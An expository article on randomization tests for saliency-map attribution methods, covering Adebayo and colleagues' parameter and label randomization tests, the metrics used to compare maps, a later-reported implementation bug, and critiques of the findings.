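# Randomization tests for saliency maps and attribution methods

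## Saliency maps and the idea of testing them on a randomized model

A saliency map is an image that shows which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's output. For a photograph that a network labels "bird", the map might be bright over the beak and wings and dark over the sky. Developers use these maps to find out what a network relies on, for instance whether it recognizes a husky by the dog's features or by the snow behind it.

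In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular methods for drawing these maps. They drew a map for a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, and drew the map again. Some methods produced nearly the same map both times, although the second network had learned nothing. Researchers have disagreed about what this result means. Some would stop using the methods that fail. Others blame how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps, or accept the test as a rough way to screen out methods but not to rank them.

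### Classifiers, logits and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one score per class. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and hands the sums on, and training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labeled examples. Between the layers sit simple non-linear units, most often ReLU units, which output max(z, 0): a positive sum z goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. With two layers the whole computation is

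S(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Deeper networks repeat the pattern.

The raw score S(x) for a class is its logit. The softmax then turns the logits of all classes into probabilities, but attribution methods usually start from the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained why in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images that maximize a class score. The probability of "dog" can go up merely because the scores of the other classes go down.

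The gradient of S is a list of d numbers, ∂S/∂xᵢ, one per pixel value. Each is the rate at which the logit rises when that pixel value increases by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass through the network, starting at the output and multiplying by the weights of each layer in turn. The backward signal passes through a ReLU unit only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass.

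An attribution method gives each input feature xᵢ a score for its contribution to the output S(x), and a saliency map shows those scores as an image. The scores have no unique solution, because a single prediction constrains d unknown scores (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). There is also no ground truth to check them against. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which found 362 publications on metrics for evaluating explanations and sorted them into 41 groups, counts this among the main difficulties. Knowing the right map would require knowing how the network reasons internally, which is what people want to learn from the map. If a map highlights the sky instead of the bird, either the method went wrong or the network relies on the sky, and nobody can tell which by looking at the map.

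### How the main methods compute their scores

The gradient map is the simplest. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear score, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image the gradient supplies the best linear approximation, so they let it stand in for the weights:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

For color images they kept the largest of the three values at each pixel.

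A gradient describes a function only in the immediate neighborhood of the input, so a gradient map can miss a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns x zero attribution, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

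Gradient times input multiplies the two:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the product of the gradient and the input is wᵢxᵢ, the amount that xᵢ adds to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that this multiplication always gives a pixel with value zero a score of zero. If black is coded as 0, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the model classifies the ball correctly. The product can also show edges from the photograph that are absent from the gradient.

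Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input. The baseline stands for the absence of any feature, and for images it is usually a black picture:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The scores of integrated gradients always sum to this change, S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

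SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Smilkov and colleagues plotted the gradient at a single pixel while they changed an image by amounts too small to see, and it fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the maps:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ M(x + gⱼ), with each gⱼ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

Here M is the gradient map, though any other map can be used instead. In the paper's examples, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little further difference.

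Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Write z for the input of a ReLU unit on the way forward and R for the signal that reaches the unit on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation lets R through when z is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required R to be positive as well:

R_new = 1(z > 0) × 1(R > 0) × R

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule discards every negative signal, which makes for sharp, clean pictures. It also means that the result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues noted themselves. Methods that send scores backward by such substitute rules are modified backpropagation methods.

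Grad-CAM works above the level of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids A¹, A², …, and each grid has high values wherever some learned pattern occurs in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weighted every grid by its average gradient and added them up:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Z is the number of cells in a grid, and the ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used. For finer detail, they enlarged it to the size of the image and multiplied it pixel by pixel with a guided backpropagation map. This combination is called Guided Grad-CAM. They used both maps because, on a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the two classes, while Grad-CAM distinguished the animals.

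Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is also a modified backpropagation method, but it passes down the output score instead of a derivative. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues treat this score as the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, according to how much each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels. Relevance is positive for evidence in favor of the class and negative for evidence against it. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints such as keeping the total fixed, not as a single algorithm, so several rules for dividing relevance are all called LRP, and they can give different maps for the same network.

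### A linear example

Take f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input x = (3, 1), where f equals 7. The gradient is (2, 1), the two weights, whatever the input. Gradient times input is (6, 1). For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the path runs from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the gradient is (2, 1) at every point of it, and the result is again (6, 1). The scores sum to 7, as completeness requires. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value for the linear case. That is a slip: with the extra factor the scores would sum to 3.5.)

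Now throw away the weights 2 and 1 and put random ones in their place, say −1 and 2.

| | Weights (2, 1) | Weights (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output f(3, 1) | 7 | −1 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 1) | (−3, 2) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (6, 1) | (−3, 2) |
| The input itself | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The last row is a "method" that ignores the model and returns the input, so it cannot change and should not be taken as an explanation of f. The other three rows all change. However, people who make saliency maps often drop the signs. Gradient times input then goes from (6, 1) to (3, 2), and x₁ ranks first both times because its input, 3, is larger than x₂'s input, 1. The absolute gradient goes from (2, 1) to (1, 2), which reverses the order. So even with two features and no hidden layers, whether a method appears to react to new weights depends partly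 on how one compares the maps.

### The two tests as procedures

The parameter randomization test does to a full network what the table does to a linear function.

1. Compute maps for the trained network on a set of inputs.
2. Replace weights with random values and leave the architecture as it is.
3. Compute maps for the same inputs again, and measure how similar they are to the first ones.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights in several ways. Full randomization replaces every weight, which leaves an untrained network of the same design. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works toward the input one layer at a time, keeping the layers already randomized as they are. Until the last step, the network has trained layers near the input and random layers near the output. The similarity between the original and new maps can be plotted against depth, ending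 with the fully randomized network. Single-layer randomization changes one layer at a time and keeps all the others as trained, which isolates how much the map depends on each layer.

They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet's thousand classes of images, for photographs. They divided it into 17 blocks and replaced all the learned values in each block, including the constants and normalization settings. They also randomized an Inception v4 network trained on X-rays of children's bones, and small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

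The label randomization test takes more work because it needs a second training run. The experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 4 may be labeled 7, and trains the same architecture on the shuffled set. The labels now have no relation to the images, but a large network can still memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until accuracy on the training set passed 95 percent, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared this network's maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. They ran this test only on the small networks.

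A network with random weights has learned nothing. A network trained on shuffled labels has adapted to real images, and its weights may well reflect what those images look like, but it has learned nothing true about which image belongs to which class. A method's maps could therefore change a lot when the weights are randomized and much less when the labels are shuffled.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

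Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to run from −1 to 1 and then used several similarity measures.

Spearman rank correlation discards the size of the scores and keeps their order. One ranks the n pixels of each map from highest to lowest, takes the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each pixel, and (if there are no ties) computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. In the linear example, the signed scores of gradient times input, (6, 1) and (−3, 2), have a correlation of −1, while their absolute values, (6, 1) and (3, 2), have a correlation of +1. The example is extreme because two features allow no values in between, but it shows why Adebayo and colleagues reported the correlation for both signed and absolute scores.

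Neither keeping the gradient's sign nor taking its absolute value is clearly correct. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, and suggested that this is because the sign depends on context, being negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. In MNIST the digit is always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class.

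The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed it to predict how much worse a compressed or blurred picture looks to a person than the original. It compares small patches at the same position in two images by their average brightness, their contrast and their structure, which means the pattern that remains after brightness and contrast have dropped out. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write it for patches A and B of two attribution maps as

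SSIM = ((2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)) × ((2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂))

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of values. Identical patches score 1. If the patches vary independently of each other, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide. They also left the signs in, although Wang and colleagues had defined the index for images, which have no negative values.

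The last measure compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). "Gradient" here means the change in brightness between neighboring pixels of the map, not the gradient of the network. One divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, tallies the directions in which brightness changes in each cell, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' tallies. Two maps with the same outlines score high even if their shading differs.

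To see what a low value looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure random noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, every measure came out within 0.005 of zero. This gives a baseline for unrelated maps, but they set no threshold above which a method fails. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) proposes counting a method as sensitive to the randomization of a layer if the SSIM falls below 0.99, a threshold taken from a table that matches SSIM values to the similarity people perceive. This is lenient, since a map could keep nearly all of its structure and still pass. Most users of the test just report the correlations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, gives absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation for the same maps, and the Pearson values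 are higher.

### The argument from invariances

Both tests apply a more general argument. Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't alter its maps. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a method is unfit for a task if it gives the same map in two situations that the task requires telling apart. A developer debugging a network needs maps that depend on what the network has learned, so a method that produces the same map after all the weights are randomized cannot help. For the label test, they give the example of explaining CT scans. An explanation that stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random would not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

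Adebayo and colleagues compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing method that marks sharp transitions between light and dark without using a network or training data. The two looked strikingly similar. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird", and a viewer who already expects the network to have found the bird will readily accept it.

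An attribution method should not necessarily respond to every change in a network's weights. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if two networks give the same output for every possible input, the method should give them the same scores, however different their weights. The parameter test therefore assumes that randomization changes what the network computes, not just its weights. This is hard to doubt for a fully randomized classifier, but it is less obvious how much the map should change for the partly randomized networks in the cascade, which still contain learned layers.

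The argument can also only rule methods out. A program that returned new random noise for every network would pass both tests with the best possible scores, because its maps would always differ. A method that fails may still be useful for some purposes. A network's architecture affects its response to images even before training, and Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map that ignores the weights may still contain information about the architecture. They would restrict such a method to tasks where that information is enough.

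## The case for rejecting methods that fail the test

People who would stop using the failing methods argue that these methods can't do what saliency maps are for. Suppose a developer suspects that a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, retrains it on huskies in summer, and draws the map again. If the method draws the dog's outline whatever the weights are, the developer gets the same reassuring picture from the faulty network and the repaired one, and can't tell whether the retraining worked. Adebayo and colleagues also call such a method inadequate for finding outliers in the data and for explaining the relationship between inputs and outputs that the model has learned.

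### The workshop paper and its conjecture

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) first made the argument in a short ICLR workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They ran the cascading randomization on Inception v3 and two small MNIST networks. They compared maps by Spearman rank correlation, because they saw ranking the parts of the input as the main use of an explanation, and averaged the results over 200 images per dataset. The ImageNet images came from ten very different classes, including banjos and scuba diving.

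Randomizing more of the network did not change the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation with the original maps fell at first, then held steady as the blocks in the middle of the network were randomized one after another. The first step of the cascade replaces the weights that produce the class scores, which is enough to make the network's predictions no better than guesses. So these maps stayed partly the same long after the network could no longer classify anything.

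To explain this, they split the network into two parts:

S(x) = f(g(x; γ); θ)

Here g stands for the lower layers, with weights γ, which turn pixels into simple features such as edges. The upper layers f, with weights θ, combine those features into class scores. Their conjecture was that a map E depends on the lower part only:

E(x) ∝ h(g(x; γ))

where h stands for whatever the particular attribution method does. The upper weights θ do not occur in this expression, so randomizing them would leave the map as it was.

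That covers the first half of the cascade, but by the end the lower weights γ are random too. For this case they added a second conjecture, that the architecture is a "strong prior". A convolutional layer slides one small filter over the whole image, and even a random filter responds to local contrasts. They pointed to Saxe and colleagues, who had found in 2011 that a simple linear classifier works surprisingly well on features from convolutional networks with random weights. In 2016, Alain and Bengio had also trained linear classifiers on features from an untrained network, of the design used in the workshop paper, and got a test error of only 2 percent on MNIST. The best features came from directly after the first layer. If an untrained first layer represents a digit this well, a map that draws mainly on that layer may look sensible without any training.

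The criticism in the workshop paper's title covers local explanation methods in general, including the plain gradient. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) then objected in *A Note about* that the correlation of nearly 1.0 for integrated gradients on MNIST depended on removing the signs of the scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper later the same year, is more selective. It reports signed correlations as well, and its leading example of a method that passes is the plain gradient.

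### Results of the parameter test

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the 17 steps on Inception v3 with a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both change. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, they report no change on any of their architectures and datasets, however degraded the model. When they randomized single layers, the maps from these two methods also stayed almost the same, whichever layer they randomized.

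In a medical example, their Inception v4 network had learned to estimate a child's age in months from an X-ray of the hand, using several thousand images that the Radiological Society of North America had released for a competition. They drew a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray, replaced all the network's weights with random values, drew the map again, and could see no difference. A doctor who used such a map to check which bones the network had relied on would have reached the same conclusion with an untrained network.

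Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to classify. The bird is still visible in their maps after several blocks have been randomized, and the maps still resemble the originals by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity. The signed rank correlation, however, goes to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. Roughly the same pixels still stand out, but whether each one counts for or against the class is now random.

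On Inception v3, the signed correlations are the same for integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient, so by this measure the three methods are equally sensitive to the weights. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless list only the gradient as passing and describe the other two as cases where visual inspection and the metrics give different results. They conclude that naive visual inspection of these maps does not distinguish networks that have a similar structure but very different weights. Scaling all maps to the same range also removes the sum of the scores, which is meaningful for integrated gradients, but they contend that this does not affect how people perceive the maps.

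Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure. In the SSIM results for Inception v3, Grad-CAM is at the top of the plot with the two guided methods, so by this measure its maps hardly changed either. Adebayo and colleagues still count it as sensitive. The result for Guided Grad-CAM is also puzzling, because the method multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. If the Grad-CAM map changes, the product must change wherever the guided backpropagation map is not zero. "No change" for Guided Grad-CAM can therefore only mean that the fine lines stayed in place, while their relative brightness must have shifted.

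### Results of the label test

Adebayo and colleagues took the idea for the second test from Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that large networks can memorize completely random labels. Adebayo's team illustrates the results with maps of a handwritten 0.

The gradient map changed substantially, with and without SmoothGrad. The Grad-CAM map also changed, breaking into more disconnected patches. The guided backpropagation map changed this time too, but for the network with shuffled labels it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only this map would probably find it plausible. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs flipped while the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst who saw only these maps could conceivably take them for legitimate explanations. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the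 background is exactly zero, and they found a similar effect on Fashion MNIST.

This evidence against guided backpropagation is weaker than the evidence from the parameter test, because the maps did change, and it is harder to interpret. A network trained on shuffled labels still has to use the strokes of a digit to recognize the image and give its memorized label, so positive scores on the strokes are not obviously wrong. The test does show that a plausible-looking map is not evidence that the network has learned the right connection between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues note that medical researchers had already built guided backpropagation into a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound images.

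### Why the input shows through

In gradient times input, only the gradient depends on the network. The black background of an MNIST image gets a score of zero with any network, so the digit stands out even if the gradient is pure noise.

Photographs have few pixels that are exactly zero, so Adebayo and colleagues used ImageNet to test how multiplying by the input affects the result. Without using a network, they multiplied an image x pixel by pixel with two unrelated random vectors, u and v, and measured how similar the products x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v were. The products resembled each other even when the random vectors changed drastically, because the image dominated both. Gradients of deep networks tend to look like noise, so a method that multiplies them by the input may mostly return the input. Some methods with quite different-looking formulas have the same problem. In ReLU networks without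 additive constants, one common version of LRP and one version of DeepLIFT (a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input) are both equal to gradient times input.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from this multiplication. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ); without it, only the averaged gradient remains. They ran the cascade ten times per layer. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on, and the SSIM was about half its value with the factor. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized. The other methods they tested without an input factor, including DeepLIFT,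 were also sensitive to the randomization as long as the methods did not modify the backward pass.

Their result supports Adebayo and colleagues' diagnosis but makes it less damaging for integrated gradients. The gradient part of the method responds to the weights, but the multiplication hides this response from anyone who only looks at the map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare maps drawn with and without the factor.

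### Edges without training

The guided methods produce maps with crisp outlines even though guided backpropagation, at least, does not multiply by the input in this way. In the comparison with an edge detector, the maps closest to the detector's output by SSIM came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had reacted least to randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and drew maps for what was left. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked much like the maps for the full photograph.

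To find out how a network can produce edges without having learned anything, they analyzed the smallest convolutional network they could write down. It slides a single filter w of 3 by 3 weights over a gray image x, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results:

S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the filter's output at position (i, j) is positive, so that the ReLU unit there is on, and 0 if the unit is off. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

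∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m running from −1 to 1

Pixel brightness does not appear in this formula. It affects the gradient only by determining which of the nine units around the pixel are on. In an evenly lit region, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. It equals the sum of the nine weights if the units are on and zero if they are off. Where light meets dark, some units switch and the gradient changes.

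A single row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 1 to 10 illustrates this. Suppose the filter multiplies a pixel's left neighbor by 4, the pixel itself by 1 and its right neighbor by −3.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter output | 2 | 2 | −25 | −16 | 20 | 20 |
| ReLU unit | on | on | off | off | on | on |
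| Gradient | 2 | −2 | −3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The row continues at constant brightness on each side. The gradient is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 on both the bright and dark stretches, and differs only at the four pixels around the jump. A picture of this gradient would show only a line at the edge, although the three weights are arbitrary. With the filter reversed, all units stay on at this jump and the gradient is 2 everywhere, so one random filter can miss an edge that another picks up. Real networks have dozens of filters in their first layer.

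The analysis shows that an outline in a saliency map is no evidence of learning, but it does not explain why guided backpropagation fails the parameter test. The formula is for the plain gradient, and on this tiny network Adebayo and colleagues found edge-like maps for the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Yet the gradient passes the test on Inception v3. For networks with many convolutional layers, they say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies". In a deep network, guided backpropagation differs from the other methods because of its rule for the backward pass, which later theoretical work examines.

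### The bug in the guided backpropagation results

Part of the published evidence against the guided methods was wrong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) reran the cascade for *When Explanations Lie*, and their guided backpropagation maps differed from those in Adebayo and colleagues' figure of the junco. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the original implementation. The bug had left the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged while the early layers, those nearest the input, were randomized.

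The claims that these maps show no change "regardless of model degradation" and that they are independent of the model's parameters must therefore be dropped. The X-ray example is also in doubt because it compares a trained network with a fully random one, the same comparison that the bug affected on Inception v3. The footnote refers only to the junco figure, but relying on the X-ray maps would be unwise unless someone has redrawn them with corrected code.

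The finding of insensitivity to the later layers still holds. In Sixt and colleagues' own experiments on the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map stayed the same when they randomized the last layer. This is enough to support the argument about explaining decisions. The last layer turns the network's features into class scores, and new weights there can change the predicted class from "junco" to "banjo". A method whose map stays the same cannot show why the network chose one over the other, and Sixt and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The argument about debugging becomes somewhat weaker, because a guided backpropagation map could in principle change when a developer repairs a fault in what the early layers have learned.

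The corrected result also fits the workshop paper better than the original did. Under the formula E(x) ∝ h(g(x; γ)), a map should depend on the lower weights but not the upper ones, and guided backpropagation behaves this way once the bug is fixed. The second conjecture, that the architecture alone produces nearly the same map even with random lower layers, no longer has its clearest example. No one has reported that the bug affects the findings on the gradient, Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues independently found the same pattern for integrated gradients.

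### How far the rejection goes

The stronger wording has nevertheless persisted. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors". Taken literally, this is too strong, because guided backpropagation depends on the network's earlier layers, though not its later ones, while an edge detector depends on none of them. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the view that gradient-based methods as a class are inadequate to Adebayo and colleagues, although the plain gradient passed both tests. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) goes further and lists irrelevance to the model's parameters among the flaws of "almost all explainability methods".

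Other researchers overstate what a pass means. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes the low similarity between maps before and after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong regions.

Adebayo and colleagues' position is hard to determine because they state it more strongly in one place than in another. In their list of contributions, they call methods that fail the test "incapable" of supporting tasks that require faithfulness to the model or to the process that generated the data. In their conclusion, they hope the paper will lead to more rigorous evaluation of new methods "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The two statements are compatible if the first is about particular tasks. A method that ignores a network's later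 layers is unfit to explain why the network preferred one class to another, however appealing its maps look, but it may still be good enough where the class hardly matters.

A randomly initialized network trained on a single photograph can remove noise from it or fill in missing parts, which is one reason Adebayo and colleagues allow some uses for maps that reflect only the architecture. Sixt and colleagues give a more practical example from brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease. The disease affects the whole brain and shows in small local features, and a scan contains no competing object to distinguish from it. A map of low-level features may be enough there, even if it doesn't depend on the layers that produce the diagnosis.

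## The case that the failures come from the measurements and the tasks

Critics of these results agree that an explanation has to depend on the model it explains, but doubt that Adebayo and colleagues' experiments can show which methods meet this requirement. Some trace the reported failures to how the team compared the maps, and others to the images and labels used to train the networks.

### Shared zeros and dropped signs

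Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, argued that two choices in the calculation explained the workshop paper's correlation of nearly 1.0 on MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues had removed the signs of the scores and included black pixels in the ranking. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same image automatically match over that area.

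A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps, and that the remaining scores are positive and unrelated between the maps. Divide the ranks by the number of pixels, so that they run from 0 to 1. Tied pixels share the average of the ranks they occupy, so every zero pixel has rank z/2. The positive pixels spread evenly over the ranks from z to 1, with an average of (1 + z)/2. The overall average is ½, which puts the zero pixels (1 − z)/2 below it and the positive pixels z/2 above it on average. Because the order among the positive pixels is unrelated, only this gap between the groups contributes to the covariance of the two rankings:

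cov = z × ((1 − z)/2)² + (1 − z) × (z/2)² = z(1 − z)/4

The variance of each ranking contains the same term plus the spread among the positive pixels:

var = z(1 − z)/4 + (1 − z) × (1 − z)²/12

The Spearman correlation is the ratio of the two:

ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

If two maps are zero at the same pixels and unrelated elsewhere, their expected rank correlation is 0 when no pixels are zero, about 0.86 when half are, and 0.98 when 80% are, which is roughly the share of black pixels in MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly found the same curve by simulating pairs of random positive vectors, where the correlation was above 0.8 once half of the entries were zero. So two maps with nothing in common except the black background would have produced the workshop paper's result.

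The zeros raise the correlation only because the signs have been removed. If the signs are kept, and positive and negative scores are equally common, the zero pixels get the average rank in both maps and add nothing to the covariance. The correlation of two unrelated maps is then zero for any share of black pixels.

Sundararajan and Taly reran the cascade on a small MNIST network and averaged over 50 images. They computed the correlation in three ways.

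| Scores compared | Rank correlation as the network becomes random |
|---|---|
| Absolute, all pixels | stays close to 1.0 |
| Absolute, only pixels that aren't black | drops sharply at the output layer, then levels off near 0.4 |
| Signed, all pixels | falls to 0.0 |

The plateau near 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input. Once the output layer is random, the gradients are effectively random too, but both maps are still multiplied by the same image. To measure how much similarity this produces, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424 (99 percent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). The plateau is therefore about as high as the image would produce without a network.

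They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate channels. As the cascade goes on, parts of a handwritten 8 flip from positive to negative. The trained network's map marks whole strokes, while the maps from randomized networks look broken up. They printed the sum of each map's scores below it. This sum approaches zero because the network's score for the original label collapses.

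They acknowledge that their objection is narrow. It covers one method on one dataset, and they claim only that the workshop paper failed to show that attribution methods are untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy. The part about zeros matters much less for photographs, which have few exactly black pixels.

Adebayo and colleagues report both versions of the correlation in their later paper, but still maintain that the visible shape misleads viewers. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the pictures and not at the numbers, and that careless drawing can lose information. Neither team tested how viewers read the maps. The objection holds for the numbers, but it doesn't help a user who looks at the usual heat map of absolute values.

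The objection doesn't apply to guided backpropagation either, because the method doesn't multiply by the input and its result is the same when the signs are kept. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran the test on 1,000 ImageNet images, computed the rank correlation with and without signs, and again found guided backpropagation insensitive.

### Smooth maps and coarse maps

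Other similarity measures can go wrong in much the same way. Cosine similarity multiplies two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists of scores. Take two unrelated maps without negative scores, both with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their cosine similarity is about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

If the maps are smooth, so that σ is only a fifth of μ, this comes to 0.96.

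*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case involving an image classifier, tested on medical images, that produces its own explanation map by scoring patches of the image. After full randomization, this map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. However, the rank correlation of the patch scores had turned negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches was 0.109, where chance gives 0.10. Judged by cosine similarity, the map barely depends on the weights, but its ranking of the patches kept nothing of the original. Two other methods in the same comparison also kept a cosine similarity close to 1 while their rankings deteriorated. For integrated gradients, whose scores vary in sign, the cosine similarity dropped to 0.628.

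*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* points out that coarse maps stay more structurally similar under randomization, and names Grad-CAM as one of the methods affected. The SSIM formula suggests why. Enlarging a 14 by 14 grid to the size of a photograph produces wide, nearly flat areas. Within a small window on such an area, both variances are close to zero, so the constant C₂ dominates and the structural factor is near 1 whatever the map shows. This may be why Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues count as passing, was next to the guided methods in their SSIM results.

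Researchers have taken up these criticisms unevenly. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but still reports the rank correlation of absolute scores that Sundararajan and Taly objected to in 2018.

### A random network may look at the right object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a problem that no similarity measure can fix. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network relies on the digit, so a correct map highlights it. A random network that represents its input at all well also responds mainly to the digit, so a correct map for that network highlights it too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld suspect something similar happens with ImageNet, where a photograph often shows a single centered object that matches the label.

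There is good evidence that random networks respond to objects in this way. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, took a random ResNet-50, a common image network, and added up the grids of numbers in its last convolutional stage. They treated the cells above the average as the object and compared the box around them with one drawn by a human. The box counted as correct if the overlap was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

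| | ImageNet | Photographs of birds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Random ResNet-50 | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8% | 19.1% |

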